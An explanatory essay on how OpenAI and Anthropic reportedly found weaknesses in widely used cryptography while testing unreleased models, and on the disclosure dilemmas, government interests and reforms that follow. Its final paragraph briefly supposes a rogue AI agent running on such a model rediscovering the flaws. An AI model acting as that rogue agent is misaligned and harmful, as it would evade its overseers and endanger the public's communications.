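On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

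They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will not publish their methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are also restricting access to the research.

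Coordinated disclosure works badly here because no single vendor can patch a weakness in mathematics. Thousands of organisations have to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems, and some will take years. Owners would have had no reason to hurry if the companies had said nothing, but publishing everything now could let attackers start work long before most owners had finished.

The companies compromised by announcing that the weaknesses exist but keeping the details secret. Owners who trust the warning can act on it, but outside experts can't check how serious the danger is. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The announcement also tells other researchers that there is something to find. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside America are doing this research too, so the secret may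 not last until everyone has moved.

The US government also has conflicting interests. The NSA advises Americans on protecting their communications, but it collects foreign ones, and a weakness in widely used cryptography could help it do that. It has publicly called for a move to the new standards, which will eventually make the weaknesses useless for spying, so it seems to have put defence first in this case. Nobody outside the government knows whether it will use the weaknesses in the meantime.

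No equities board reviews the companies' decisions about whom to tell. They chose to tell the US government, so other governments and their citizens have to rely on what it decides to share. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan OpenAI has published for handling AI-found software flaws, based on its experience with PHP, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That gives the decision to people who can fix the problem and have no interest in exploiting it. But cryptographic standards have no equivalent maintainers who can fix everyone's systems, so somebody else would have to decide which countries and companies hear first.

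Some of the reforms proposed for governments would suit AI companies. The companies could set a date for publishing the details of their findings, let an independent body review any extension, and promise to warn affected organisations immediately if someone steals the findings. A fixed date would be risky if hospitals or power companies were still using the old cryptography by then. But without one, the companies could keep postponing publication, and the slowest organisations would have less reason to hurry.

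Locking up the research notes only partly protects the findings, because the models that produced them might be able to find the weaknesses again. A thief who stole such a model's weights, or a rogue agent already running on the model, might not need the notes.
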